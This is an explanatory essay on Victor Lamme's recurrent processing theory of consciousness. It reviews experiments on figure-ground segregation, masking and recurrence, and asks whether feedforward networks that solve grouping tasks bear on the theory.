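# Whether feedforward success at grouping tasks bears on recurrent processing theory

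## Recurrent processing theory, grouping tasks and the question between them

Recurrent processing theory (RPT) is a neuroscientific theory of conscious perception, developed mainly for vision. Its chief author is Victor Lamme of the University of Amsterdam. According to the theory, visual content becomes conscious when the brain's sensory areas process it in loops, with signals returning to neurons that have already responded. This happens before the person uses the content in thought or report.

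Much of the evidence for RPT comes from experiments on grouping, which means assigning separate parts of an image to one contour, surface or object. In these experiments, loop-dependent activity tends to appear when a subject sees a grouped figure and to be absent when the subject doesn't see it. But artificial neural networks without loops can solve some grouping tasks. Whether that counts against RPT depends on how the theory connects loops, grouping and experience.

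### Feedforward and recurrent processing

In a feedforward network, signals pass once from input to output, and no unit's activity (a unit is a neuron or its artificial counterpart) returns to influence it. A recurrent network contains loops, so a unit's later activity depends partly on its earlier activity.

The visual cortex has loops everywhere, but its first response to a new image is a fast one-way pass that Lamme calls the feedforward sweep. Signals enter at V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and move up through areas that respond to increasingly complex properties. In *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), Lamme put the time spent at each level at about 10 milliseconds, so the image affects activity across the whole brain within 100 to 150 milliseconds. During this sweep, neurons respond selectively to colour, motion and depth from their first spikes, and some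 to faces.

Two kinds of connection complete the loops. Horizontal connections link neurons within a single area, such as two V1 neurons that respond to neighbouring patches of the image. Feedback connections run from a higher area to a lower one, for example from an area where neurons respond to faces to one where they respond to short edges.

### Grouping and figure-ground segregation

In one example of grouping, a page is covered in short dashes at random angles, except for a dozen that lie end to end along a curve. Most people see the curve, although no ink connects the dashes.

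In figure-ground segregation, the visual system also has to determine which region is an object in front and which is the surface behind it. Lamme (2020), in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, illustrated this with the stimulus he has studied for much of his career. Short line segments fill the image, and inside one square patch they slant differently from the rest. Viewers see a textured square lying on a textured background that seems to continue behind it. For them to see this, the visual system has to group the segments with similar slants, separate the two groups, and treat one of them as the figure. Perceptual organisation is the broader function that includes grouping, figure-ground segregation and the layout of objects in a scene.

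A V1 neuron responds to one small patch of the image, and a line segment in that patch looks the same whether it belongs to the square or to the background. Telling the two cases apart requires information about segments farther away. Loops might help because horizontal and feedback connections can carry that information to the neuron.

But a network could conceivably find the answer without loops. It could stack layers, with each unit combining signals from a wider patch than the units below it, until some unit near the top takes in the whole square. The answer could then be read off at the top, with nothing sent back down. Brains do some grouping in roughly this way. According to Lamme and Roelfsema's *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing* (2000), the feedforward sweep rapidly groups feature combinations that are hardwired in the visual brain. Lamme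 gives the example of cells selective for both an orientation and a direction of motion, which join the two features without any loop.

### Phenomenal and access consciousness

RPT is a theory of phenomenal consciousness, which the philosopher Ned Block distinguished from access consciousness in 1995. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to have an experience, such as how red looks to someone seeing it. According to the summary of Block's account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018), a content is access conscious when the person can freely use it to reason and to decide what to do or say.

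Experience and access usually go together. A person who sees a red cup can also reach for it and mention it. Whether one can occur without the other has long been disputed, and a classic 1960 experiment by George Sperling shows why. Sperling briefly flashed an array of 12 letters (for example, for 300 milliseconds). People could typically name only three or four, yet they claimed to have seen more. Lamme takes results like this as a sign that experience is richer than what people can access. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people who report having seen further letters must have some access to them, even if not to their identities. This difficulty is general, because researchers normally learn about an experience from a report, and a report is itself an instance of access.

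### The four stages of visual processing

Lamme divides the brain's response to an image, here the textured square, into four stages. The approximate timings below come from Lamme's part of Mudrik, Boly and colleagues' *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (2025), in which proponents of five theories set out their views.

1. Shallow feedforward processing, up to about 100 milliseconds. Neurons in visual cortex extract features such as colour, motion and, for the square, the slant of each line segment.
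2. Deep feedforward processing, reaching frontal motor areas at about 200 milliseconds. The sweep now prepares actions, and it can influence behaviour without any experience of the stimulus.
3. Local recurrence, beginning at around the same time as the deep sweep. Higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones, and neurons in the lower areas adjust their activity to the wider context. V1 neurons responding to segments inside the square become more active than those responding to the background.
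4. Widespread recurrence, which comes last and to which Lamme attaches no figure. The loops now take in frontal regions, and the viewer can hold the square in working memory and say that it was there.

The timings are loose. Lamme's 2006 estimate has the sweep crossing the whole brain somewhat sooner, and Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme, in *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex* (2001), found that the V1 activity missing when monkeys fail to see a stimulus starts later than 100 milliseconds. Nor do the stages form a simple queue, since deep feedforward processing and local recurrence overlap in time. Lamme arranges them along two axes. One is how deep into the brain the processing goes, which depends on attention, and the other is whether the processing is feedforward or recurrent. (The 2020 paper has a different list of four stages, running from fully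 invisible stimuli to visible and attended ones. It ranks stimuli by visibility.)

Lamme holds that experience begins at stage 3. In his view, local recurrence in visual cortex is enough for a phenomenal experience of the square, even if the viewer never attends to it and would deny having seen it. Widespread recurrence adds access. Lamme describes this as the difference between "seeing" and "knowing".

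Global workspace theory puts experience at stage 4. Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988 as a model of cognition, and Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed the neural version. On their account, a content is conscious when a widely distributed set of neurons, including some in parietal and prefrontal cortex, amplifies it and broadcasts it to systems for memory, evaluation, action and speech. Dehaene calls the sudden onset of this state ignition. Workspace theorists call a visual content "preconscious" if it is strong enough to be accessed but has not entered the workspace, and they classify much of what Lamme counts as experience this way.

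Lamme argues for the earlier stage partly by elimination. People report an experience when recurrence spans both visual and frontal areas, so either the frontal involvement or the recurrence must matter. In masking experiments, a second image follows the first so closely that people do not see the first, yet the unseen image can still activate frontal neurons. Lamme therefore settles on recurrence. But masking shows only that frontal activation alone is not sufficient for experience, so experience may still require both frontal activation and recurrence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that workspace theorists can accept local recurrence as a correlate of experience, or even as a necessary condition, and still deny that it is sufficient.

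### Three claims about recurrence

Discussions of RPT and grouping easily run together three claims:

1. Any system needs recurrence in order to group.
2. Primate brains group by means of recurrence.
3. Experience requires recurrence.

If a feedforward network solves a grouping task, that directly contradicts only the universal claim that any system needs recurrence to group. A narrower version may survive, because a network that picks out short curves, for example, does not show that a feedforward network of practical size could follow long and tangled ones. It is also doubtful that Lamme ever held the universal claim. Lamme and Roelfsema write that recurrence is necessary "in many cases" before the features of an object are attentively grouped, and they attribute some grouping to the feedforward sweep alone.

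A feedforward network's success at grouping doesn't show that primates group without recurrence, because different mechanisms can perform the same task. Evidence about how primates group has to come from brains, and Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) describe the evidence for recurrent computation in the primate brain as "unequivocal". They cite the wiring of the cortex, the time course of neural responses, and experiments in which an intervention disturbs perception when it is timed to coincide with returning signals reaching a visual area. They find it less obvious why the brain uses a recurrent algorithm at all, and the success of deep feedforward networks has made that question more pressing.

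The claim that experience requires recurrence is not about grouping. Refuting it with a feedforward network would require showing that the network has experiences, which a high score on a grouping task does not show. The claim can also be challenged without a network. *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010), a commentary on Lamme, suggests that people may consciously perceive the gist of a scene through feedforward processing alone. It also cites recordings of recurrent processing in visual cortex for objects that the subject does not consciously see. Those recordings bear on the converse claim, also part of recurrent processing theory, that recurrence is sufficient for experience, on which a feedforward network has no direct bearing.

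So the three claims are logically separate, and someone could accept the last two while giving up the first. But some of the reasons people have for thinking that experience requires recurrence involve grouping. One argument is that conscious seeing always involves perceptual organisation, and perceptual organisation requires recurrence, so conscious seeing requires recurrence. The argument is valid, but its second premise is a version of the claim about any system, and a feedforward system that solves grouping tasks gives us reason to doubt that premise.

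If the premise is limited to primate brains, it has good evidence behind it, but it supports only the conclusion that conscious seeing comes with recurrence in primates. This result is weaker than it may look, because if organisation and recurrence always occur together in the brain, a correlation between recurrence and experience is equally a correlation between organisation and experience. Recordings of the two together cannot show which of them experience depends on. A feedforward solver matters here because it shows that organisation can occur without recurrence, at least for some tasks.

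Lamme also has arguments that do not involve grouping. One is from masking. Another is that recurrent activity makes connected neurons fire at the same time, which triggers the synaptic changes that underlie learning. The dispute is therefore over how much the claim about experience depends on the two claims about grouping, and how well supported it would be without them.

### The two positions

On one view, feedforward success at grouping is not evidence against RPT, because the theory is about a kind of processing and doesn't predict which tests a machine can pass. Its defenders already accept that feedforward processing can, without experience, pick out faces or, when stimuli are masked, engage the brain's control over its own responses. A network that groups without loops would be another example of what unconscious processing can do. The evidence for RPT comes from what happens in the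 brains of people and monkeys when they see or fail to see a stimulus, and an engineering result doesn't change those observations. If the theory is right, the network groups the dashes without seeing them.

Critics reply that this defence saves the theory by giving up what made it explanatory. Recurrence looked like a good candidate for the basis of experience because it seemed to explain why people see whole, organised scenes instead of loose features. Lamme argues that local recurrence accounts for the unity of conscious vision because it carries out grouping, figure-ground organisation and related functions. If a system without loops can carry out the same functions, critics ask what else the loops contribute to experience. A defender who answers that experience just is recurrent activity, whatever that activity achieves, gives up the explanation. This answer also faces the objection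 that Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2018) raise in *The Unfolding Argument* against several theories, including Lamme's. They argue that a feedforward system can match the behaviour of any recurrent one, so no behavioural test could show that the loops matter. A defender who answers instead that experience is the organisation, which brains happen to achieve through loops, avoids this objection but can no longer dismiss a feedforward network that organises a scene as well as a brain does.

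## The masked figure: grouping, recurrence and visibility in the brain

Grouping became evidence for RPT because it lets researchers distinguish recurrent from feedforward activity in a single neuron. A V1 neuron's receptive field is the small part of the visual field where a stimulus can make it fire. If an experimenter keeps the line segment in that field the same and changes the rest of the image, any difference in firing must come from signals about other parts of the image, probably carried by loops. The next step is to check whether the difference appears only when the subject sees the figure.

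### The textured figure in V1

Lamme recorded this difference in awake macaque monkeys (*The neurophysiology of figure-ground segregation in primary visual cortex*, 1995). The monkeys were trained to move their eyes to the square, which was either his textured version or one made of dots moving in a different direction from the dots around it. Almost every neuron fired significantly more when its receptive field lay on the square than when it lay on similar elements in the background. The extra firing occurred across the whole square and disappeared just outside it. It began 30 to 40 milliseconds after the neuron's first response, and its strength was unrelated to how selective the neuron was for orientation or direction.

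*Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing*, a review, divides the response into finer steps. V1 neurons respond to the slant of the segments about 40 milliseconds after the image appears, to the boundary of the square about 40 milliseconds later, and to the square as a whole after roughly another 40. When experimenters removed higher visual areas, the neurons still responded to slant and boundary but no longer to the whole square. The loss of that response is better evidence for feedback than the delay is, because feedback fibres conduct signals about as fast as feedforward ones. Boundaries may need only shorter loops, such as horizontal connections within V1.

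### Anaesthesia and missed figures

If the late firing is connected with seeing, it should disappear in an unconscious animal. Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse tested this in *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia* (1998). They recorded from V1 while awake monkeys viewed textured figures, then repeated the recordings under anaesthesia. Anaesthesia suppressed the difference between the neurons' responses to figure and background but did not affect their ordinary tuning to what lay in their receptive fields.

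But anaesthesia changes more than consciousness, and the choice of drug may matter. According to *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches* (2020), the 1998 experiment used isoflurane, which affects bottom-up and top-down connections differently in rodent auditory cortex. The 2020 recordings were made under fentanyl, which relieves pain without causing unconsciousness, and showed weak figure-ground signals in V4, a higher visual area. The two experiments differed in both drug and brain area, so we can't tell from them whether the loss of consciousness or some more specific effect of isoflurane removed the signal in V1.

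Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme used no drugs in *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex*. They compared trials on which the same waking monkeys detected or missed a textured figure. The monkeys had to look towards the figure, or keep their eyes still on the 20% of trials without one. On about 8% of the trials with a figure, they kept their eyes still anyway, and the late V1 activity that normally distinguishes figure from background was missing.

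This is probably the most direct link between figure-ground activity and seeing in monkeys, but keeping still is an ambiguous response. A monkey might have seen something faint and not been sure enough to move its eyes, or its attention might have lapsed. Lamme's reading of the data requires that the monkeys didn't see the figures they missed. A lapse of attention wouldn't establish that, because he holds that people can experience a figure they don't attend to.

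### Hiding a figure with a mask

Masking gives researchers more control over which figures a subject sees. In an experiment published in 2002, Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse showed monkeys a textured figure on the left or right, followed by a mask of randomly placed textured squares. When the mask came within 50 milliseconds, the monkeys could only guess where the figure had been, and the figure-ground difference in V1 was absent. The V1 neurons still responded vigorously to the slant of the segments. At longer intervals, detection and the figure-ground difference returned together.

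Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme found a similar pattern in people, using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. In *Masking disrupts reentrant processing in human visual cortex* (2007), they reported that when a mask reduced people's detection of a textured square to chance, feedforward activity survived but the signals researchers associate with feedback did not. They concluded that masking works at least partly by disrupting feedback.

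A mask also shortens the time the visual system has to process an image, which might impair many processes at once. In 2012 Fahrenfort, Lamme and colleagues hid faces without a mask. They showed each eye a face made of textured lines, with the line directions reversed between the eyes, so that the face vanished when the brain combined the two images. A brain area that responds selectively to faces still responded differently to the invisible faces than to other images. Strong interactions between this area and earlier visual areas occurred only with visible faces. But combining the images had also removed the texture boundary that made each face a figure, so grouping disappeared along with these interactions.

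### Kanizsa figures and the attentional blink

Researchers have also tried to separate the effects of masking from those of inattention. Many of these experiments use the Kanizsa triangle, three black discs that each have a wedge cut out, arranged so that the cuts line up. Viewers see a bright triangle lying over three whole discs, with edges that run across blank space. Rotating the discs makes the triangle disappear but leaves the parts almost the same, so comparing the two arrangements can isolate brain activity that comes from integrating the parts.

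Fahrenfort, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Perceptual integration without conscious access*, showed 11 people a rapid stream of red distractors containing two black targets. Each target was either a Kanizsa figure or a control. On some trials they masked the second target strongly. On others they presented it 300 milliseconds after the first, which produces an attentional blink, when people often miss a second target because they are still processing the first.

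The researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort recordings into categories, to tell from the EEG whether a target was a Kanizsa figure. Its accuracy peaked at about 264 milliseconds, when it relied mainly on activity at the back of the head. This activity seems to have been related to what people saw, since across 12 pairs of Kanizsa and control images, how well the classifier told a pair apart accounted for 61% of the variation in how well people did.

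Masking abolished the integration signal but left intact an earlier signal, at about 80 to 90 milliseconds, that distinguished high-contrast from low-contrast images. The attentional blink made people miss more figures but caused no significant drop in the integration signal. A later signal, at about 406 milliseconds, fell along with detection. It resembled the P300, a brain response that many researchers link to conscious access.

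Fahrenfort and colleagues concluded that the brain can integrate a figure without giving the person conscious access to it. Their result does not settle whether the person experiences the missed figure. Lamme would say the person does, while a workspace theorist would call the figure preconscious.

Another problem with the comparison was that the strong masks had reduced detection much more than the blink had. In a control experiment with weaker masks and only six participants, the integration signal fell with performance but did not vanish. Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*, therefore tested 30 people and adjusted the strength of the masks until people detected masked and blinked figures equally well. People's confidence also predicted their accuracy equally well in the two conditions.

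Their new stimulus contained the Kanizsa discs and a separate set of line elements that could form an ordinary, non-illusory triangle. With it they could separate the response to aligned edges from the additional response to the illusion. They found the following:

- At 75 to 95 milliseconds, the response to local contrast was largely intact in both conditions, although masking weakened it slightly.
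- At 140 to 190 milliseconds, masking impaired the response to aligned edges more than the blink did.
- At 200 to 250 milliseconds, masking abolished the additional response to the illusion, and the blink had no detectable effect on it.
- At 375 to 475 milliseconds, both conditions weakened the response to the illusion by about the same amount, in line with people's performance.

These results make it hard to attribute the earlier finding to task difficulty. Noorman and colleagues think the responses between 140 and 250 milliseconds reflect local recurrence, in which horizontal connections process the aligned edges and feedback contributes to the illusion. They acknowledge that EEG can't show this directly, and that other evidence conflicts with such a neat division between horizontal connections and feedback.

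The results also complicate the link between recurrence and visibility. The supposed marker of local recurrence differed between the two conditions even though people's reports were equally accurate. With masking, people still detected the illusion better than chance, although the EEG showed no detectable illusion-specific response. They may have judged from the aligned edges, or the EEG may have missed a weak response. Lamme could answer that reports measure access, and that people experienced the blinked figures more fully than the masked ones. That fits the data, but it assumes the distinction between experience and access that the experiment would need to test. Noorman and colleagues suggest combining their EEG markers with methods that don't ask participants for a report.

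### Switching off the late response

Researchers did not directly change the late activity in V1 in any of these experiments. They changed the stimulus or the subject's state, or waited for a monkey to miss a figure, and then recorded what happened. Another part of the brain might therefore detect the figure, and the late activity in V1 might follow without contributing to detection. To test for this, a researcher has to interrupt the late activity, leave the first response intact and see whether detection gets worse.

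Kirchberger, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *The essential role of recurrent processing for figure-ground perception in mice*, did this using optogenetics, which controls genetically modified neurons with light. The mice licked a spout on the left or right to show where a patterned figure stood out from its background. Silencing V1 at different times showed that the mice needed the delayed phase of the V1 response to separate figure from background. Silencing higher visual areas weakened the figure-ground difference in V1, which is direct evidence that feedback helps produce it.

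Kirchberger and colleagues also identified part of the circuit inside V1. Figures increased the activity of VIP cells, a type of inhibitory neuron, and reduced the activity of another type, which contains somatostatin. As a result, V1's main excitatory neurons became more active. Silencing the VIP cells weakened the figure-ground difference.

Magnetic stimulation allows a less precise version of this test in people. Wokke, Sligte and colleagues (2012), in *Two critical periods in early visual cortex during figure–ground segregation*, used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt V1 and V2 at different times after an image appeared. Pulses at around 100 milliseconds impaired the detection of figures. Pulses at around 240 milliseconds selectively impaired judgements that required people to separate the figure's surface from the background. Early visual cortex evidently still contributed long after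 the feedforward sweep had passed through it.

These interventions leave some doubts. Silencing V1 late in its response stops feedback from having any effect there, but it also cuts off whatever V1 is still sending to higher areas, and some of the damage could come from that lost output. Mice may also be a poor guide to primates. *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* (2023) reports that no neuron recorded in three mouse visual areas responded consistently to a figure across all the textures used. *Involvement of superior colliculus in complex figure detection of mice* (2024) reports that the superior colliculus, a visual structure in the midbrain rather than the cortex, also contributes to figure detection and responds more strongly to figures than to backgrounds.

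The mouse experiment has a more basic limit as evidence about consciousness. A correct lick shows that the mouse located the figure, but the mouse might have done so without experiencing it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that mouse brains use recurrence for grouping, but much weaker evidence that experience requires recurrence.

### Grouping and recurrence without awareness

Some experiments seem to show grouping in people who are unaware of the stimulus. Kimchi, Devyatko and Sabary (2018) describe several that used Kanizsa figures. In one, a figure suppressed from awareness became visible sooner than a control made from the same parts, though Moors and colleagues later disputed whether this reflected illusory contours. In two others, masked Kanizsa figures influenced people's judgements of a shape shown afterwards. This is indirect evidence, because the positions of the discs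 might produce the influence without any illusory triangle. Another experiment found that illusory contours could survive crowding, in which nearby clutter makes the discs hard to identify.

Two papers from 2016 reached opposite conclusions about whether people can see an illusory contour without being aware of the shapes that produce it. In *Induction of Kanizsa Contours Requires Awareness of the Inducing Context*, Banica and Schwarzkopf (2016) masked the shapes and asked people to judge the contour's orientation. In a second experiment, they used a different type of mask and a location task that people normally do better when an illusory contour is present. They found no sign of illusory contours when people were unaware of the shapes.

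In *Perceptual overloading reveals illusory contour perception without awareness of the inducers*, Persuh, Emmanouil and Ro (2016) reported that people can perceive illusory contours without being aware of the shapes that induce them. They argued that brief displays and masks may restrict the visual input so much that grouping fails for reasons unrelated to awareness. If they are right, many masking results are weaker evidence for RPT than they appear, because a mask could prevent both grouping and awareness without either depending on the other. In his 2020 review, Lamme accepts that the evidence on Kanizsa figures under suppression is conflicting and that some visual inference may occur without awareness, but he maintains that figure-ground organisation of textured figures does not.

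Recurrence may also occur without awareness, as in the recordings that Tsuchiya and van Boxtel cite in *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?*. Experiments on two anaesthetised macaques add to the difficulty. About a fifth of their V1 neurons still responded differently to an edge depending on which side of it the object lay, a proportion similar to that in awake monkeys. The effect was stronger when more of the signal flow came from the cortical layers that receive feedback and horizontal input. Determining which side of an edge belongs to the object is part of figure-ground organisation, so anaesthesia doesn't seem to remove all figure-ground signals from V1, even if it removes the late response to Lamme's textured figures.

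*Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex* (2026) gives another reason for caution about neural signs of visibility. Researchers showed conflicting images to the two eyes of mice, which weakens the cortical response to one image. Scientists once linked this effect directly to conscious perception, but it persisted strongly under anaesthesia in 127 neurons from five mice. Although the effect is a different signal from figure-ground enhancement, it shows that a neural change can accompany a change in what an awake animal sees and still occur when the animal is unconscious.

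RPT's defenders can resist some of these cases by saying that the recurrence produced an experience the subject couldn't access or report. This is plausible for a figure missed during an attentional blink, but much less so for an anaesthetised animal, where defenders would do better to say that the remaining recurrence was too limited to produce one. They would then need to specify how much recurrence is enough, without using the presence of experience as the test.

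Tsuchiya and van Boxtel's suggestion that people consciously perceive a scene's gist without recurrence is also open to doubt. Even if people can categorise a scene too quickly for much feedback, recurrent processing may have begun by the time they experience it. To make the case convincing, a researcher would have to block recurrence and show that people still experienced the gist.

### Why the three are hard to separate

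Together, the experiments give good evidence that mammalian brains use recurrent processing to separate many figures from their backgrounds. They don't show that brains need it for every visual task. *On the Necessity of Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition* (2021) tested 60 people and found that recurrence was critical for separating an object from a complex background, but that feedforward activity may be enough for an isolated object.

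The connection with experience is less secure, because these experiments don't separate recurrence from grouping. A mask that disrupts the recurrent loops also disrupts the grouping. Optogenetics doesn't solve this problem, because interrupting the loops also interrupts the grouping if the loops carry it out.

In the brain, the hardwired grouping of features in the feedforward sweep survives anaesthesia and masking, so not every kind of grouping can be enough for experience. But this grouping joins features at one location and doesn't organise a scene, which leaves open whether experience depends on the recurrent loops or on the larger organisation they help to produce.

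To decide between these possibilities, researchers would need a brain that organised a whole scene without loops, or one whose loops ran normally without organising the scene. In either case, they would also need some way of knowing what the subject experienced. Models can meet the first condition in a simple form. In *Feedback Enhances Feedforward Figure-Ground Segmentation by Changing Firing Mode* (2011), a two-layer network of simulated neurons used feedforward inhibition to separate a basic figure from its background, and feedback then strengthened the result. Nobody has yet produced the equivalent in a living brain.

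## Lamme's own statements: what the theory says experience is

The experiments leave open whether experience depends on recurrence or on the organisation it helps to produce, but RPT itself might take a side. Lamme has written about the question for two decades, and his papers support at least three answers:

- On the identity reading, experience is recurrent activity itself, whatever that activity achieves.
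- On the organisation reading, experience is perceptual organisation, which brains happen to carry out by recurrence.
- On the algorithm reading, experience is perceptual organisation carried out in a particular way, by a computation that repeatedly updates its own earlier results.

Lamme doesn't use these labels, and the readings hardly differ for ordinary human vision. They differ on whether a feedforward system would have experience if it organised a scene as well as a person does.

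### Experience as recurrence

By 2006, Lamme thought researchers were coming to accept that experience requires recurrence. He found the question "is recurrency in itself sufficient for conscious experience?" much more challenging. Grouping is secondary in his 2006 paper. He writes that recurrence lets areas that process different attributes exchange information, and would thus "support perceptual grouping".

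Lamme wrote that, at first sight, any recurrent processing without reportable awareness would falsify the idea that recurrence is sufficient, and he discussed two apparent cases. When experimenters made monkeys more cautious by adding trials without a figure, recurrent signals appeared in V1 even when the monkeys failed to report a figure. When Scholte and colleagues had people concentrate on a stream of letters, half of them later said they had not noticed textured squares around the letters, although recordings showed recurrent activity between their visual areas. Lamme replied that caution, inattention or forgetting could explain the missing reports. He wanted researchers to give neural evidence the same weight as behavioural evidence, and he came close to defining experience as a brain process when he wrote of "conscious experience (in the neural sense)" in people who deny having seen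 anything.

In Mudrik and colleagues, Lamme recalls that the result with the cautious monkeys inspired him to propose that "recurrent activation in itself is sufficient for having the phenomenal experience". He adds that RPT gives consciousness an "independent ontology", meaning that consciousness is separate from attention and cognition. He says the difference between unconscious and conscious processing corresponds to the difference between feedforward and recurrent processing in the brain.

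These passages probably fit the identity reading best, but they don't quite state it. Lamme's next sentences make clear that by "in itself" he means without attention, access or report. The signals were figure-ground signals, so the monkeys' brains were separating a figure from its background at the time, and Lamme wasn't considering recurrence that organises nothing. Recurrence could also be sufficient for experience because of something it produces, in which case experience might be the product.

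*The Crack of Dawn* (2015), a longer essay, gives the identity reading more support. In it, Lamme asked whether grouping and figure-ground segregation might "only happen to go along with consciousness because they take more time". The brain can categorise a face during the fast, unconscious feedforward sweep, yet grouping a few slanted lines into a square seems to depend on consciousness. How sophisticated a task appears is therefore a poor guide to whether it involves experience. For a V1 neuron to signal whether its line segment belongs to the figure or the background, information has to cross about 20 millimetres of visual cortex in an exchange that takes many steps. Lamme proposed that conscious representations depend on recurrent processing that extends over enough space and time. If so, grouping accompanies experience only because it is one of the tasks that need such processing.

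In a footnote, Lamme goes further and suggests that the speed and physical scale of the exchange might themselves be critical, so that the same amount of information exchanged much faster in a supercomputer, or over the smaller distances of a microchip, would produce no sensation. He offers this only as a possibility, but if it is right, two systems could organise a scene equally well and differ in experience because of their physical workings.

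If the identity reading is right, a feedforward system has no experience of a scene even if it organises the scene as well as a person does, and its performance gives us no reason to doubt RPT.

Lamme has not always been sure that recurrence is crucial to experience. Recurrence keeps neurons in higher visual areas active for longer, and how long face-selective neurons stay active correlates strongly with whether people see a masked face. In 2006 Lamme listed as an open question whether this prolonged activity could sustain experience without any recurrence. He suggested testing this by using magnetic pulses to interrupt feedback to V1 while recording from the face-selective neurons.

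The identity reading is also hard to test. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* (2008) objects that, on Lamme's model, a missing report can't show that experience is absent, and only recurrence can show that it is present. Experience could still turn out to be recurrence, as water turned out to be H₂O, but chemists could recognise water before they knew its composition. It is unclear how researchers who set reports aside could recognise experience before checking for recurrence.

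### Experience as organisation

In his 2020 paper, Lamme started from visual functions and brought in the neural mechanism later. He asked which functions still occur when people don't see the stimulus, since a function that occurs without experience can't be enough to generate it. This ruled out feature extraction and the recognition of categories such as faces. Grouping, figure-ground segregation and related functions remained, and he concluded that perceptual organisation is "central to understanding the transition from unconscious to conscious seeing". In his summary for general readers, he calls perceptual organisation the "machine" that generates the conscious percept.

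Lamme was looking for functions such that "without them, no conscious percept, with them, the percept follows automatically". Taken literally, this makes organisation both necessary and sufficient for conscious seeing, and the brain achieves that organisation through recurrence. He cites his own *How neuroscience will change our view on consciousness* (2010) for these separate roles. But he concedes that necessity and sufficiency are hard to establish in practice and that most of the evidence is correlational. He concludes that organisation "probably" best explains the transition from unconscious to conscious vision, which is a weaker claim than saying that experience is organisation.

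The strongest support for the organisation reading is a table in Mudrik and colleagues that the theories' proponents prepared. It lists RPT's metaphysical commitment as functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays and not what it is made of. A parenthesis adds that the functions to be explained "happen to be mediated by recurrent interactions in most brains". The words "happen to" and "most" suggest that some other brain, or something that isn't a brain, could perform the same functions without recurrence. In 2015 Lamme had asked whether grouping merely happened to accompany consciousness, whereas the table describes recurrence as the part that could have been otherwise.

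The same paper contains an even more direct sentence, but it isn't Lamme's. It comes from the closing discussion, written mainly by Liad Mudrik and Lucia Melloni, who mediated the debate behind the paper. They report that the theorists couldn't agree on a criterion for detecting a conscious state, and that for RPT "the mere presence of perceptual organization suffices". Mudrik and Melloni don't defend the theory, and their summary concerns how to detect experience. Perceptual organization may be a good enough sign of experience without being experience itself.

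Still, Lamme had said nearly the same thing ten years earlier, in the 2015 essay, where he called grouping and segregation a defining characteristic of conscious vision. He wrote that wherever they occur, "there is conscious vision, regardless of whether there is conscious access or report". The mediators' summary is therefore fair, apart from an important qualification about the type of grouping.

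On the organisation reading, a feedforward system sees a scene if it organises the scene as well as a person does. Lamme opens the 2015 essay by comparing a person with a digital camera that can find a face, write a name under it and wait for everyone to smile. He assumes the camera doesn't see, partly because each pixel registers its patch of light independently of the others. A camera that grouped the patches into objects and surfaces would no longer differ from a person in that respect, and on the organisation reading the wiring of its circuits wouldn't matter.

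Lamme considers the objection that people see things that hardly need organising, such as a single black line on a white page. He answers that neurons in many visual areas respond to the line at different spatial scales, and that recurrent interactions have to integrate these responses with one another and with the line's colour, depth and background. Lines are also easier to mask than faces, which suggests that seeing a line takes more processing than its simplicity implies. This answer is plausible, but it stretches the idea of organisation. If combining several responses to one line counts as organisation, it becomes harder to say which forms of visual processing don't.

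Other researchers deny that organisation marks the boundary between conscious and unconscious processing. Mudrik and colleagues report that Dehaene insisted in the debate that a theory of consciousness needs to explain only conscious perceptual organisation, not perceptual organisation in general. That assumes some organisation is unconscious. Melloni had also argued, in *Consciousness as Inference in Time*, her commentary on Lamme's 2015 essay, that integrating information is unlikely, on its own, to distinguish conscious from unconscious processing. Lamme agrees that some integration is unconscious, which is why he qualifies his claim about grouping.

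### Experience as a way of organising

Lamme requires the grouping to be "incremental", a term he takes from his colleague Pieter Roelfsema. Roelfsema distinguishes it from base grouping, which is hardwired and occurs in the feedforward sweep. For example, a V1 neuron responds to a line because it receives signals that originate in a row of cells in the retina. In incremental grouping, no single neuron has the right wiring, so many neurons have to combine their information over several steps. Lamme's main example of incremental grouping is the textured square.

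A face-selective neuron shows how such a process can refine an earlier response. Its first spikes distinguish faces from other objects and little else. About 50 milliseconds later, its response also depends on the face's expression and viewing angle. Information about whose face it is, regardless of viewing angle, appears after a delay of about 200 milliseconds. Lamme says that by then the neuron has established recurrent interactions with neurons at lower and higher levels.

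Lamme builds this into a proposal about what consciousness is for. The brain doesn't need consciousness to represent something if a single specialised mechanism can do it. Otherwise, several mechanisms have to interact, and the result is a conscious representation. If the same visual problem keeps coming up, these interactions cause learning, and the brain grows new connections that solve the problem in milliseconds. Those connections form "dedicated modules", which he says "can do the job unconsciously".

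This passage is awkward for the organisation reading. If the brain can do the same job in two ways, and only the slower, interactive way involves experience, then experience depends on how the job gets done. The table in Mudrik and colleagues also supports this, since it lists RPT's key computational feature as perceptual organisation, integration and inference "by means of interactions between units representing individual features". A functionalist can accept that dependence, because a computation is something a system does, and different physical parts can carry it out.

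However, it is doubtful that a trained module does the same job. Someone who practises finding textured patches gets better at it, but presumably still sees the patches. Lamme could reply that the module finds the patch quickly and without experience, and that recurrent processing then produces the experience, as he thinks happens with faces. But then the module has taken over only the task of finding the patch, not that of organising the scene, so the example no longer shows that a feedforward process could organise a scene unconsciously. Lamme also acknowledges that the link between consciousness and learning is controversial, since many experiments seem to show perceptual learning without consciousness.

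The algorithm reading probably fits Lamme's writings as a whole best. It explains why he insists on both organisation and recurrence, and why he thinks fast, hardwired grouping is unconscious. But no single passage states it, and it is partly a reconstruction.

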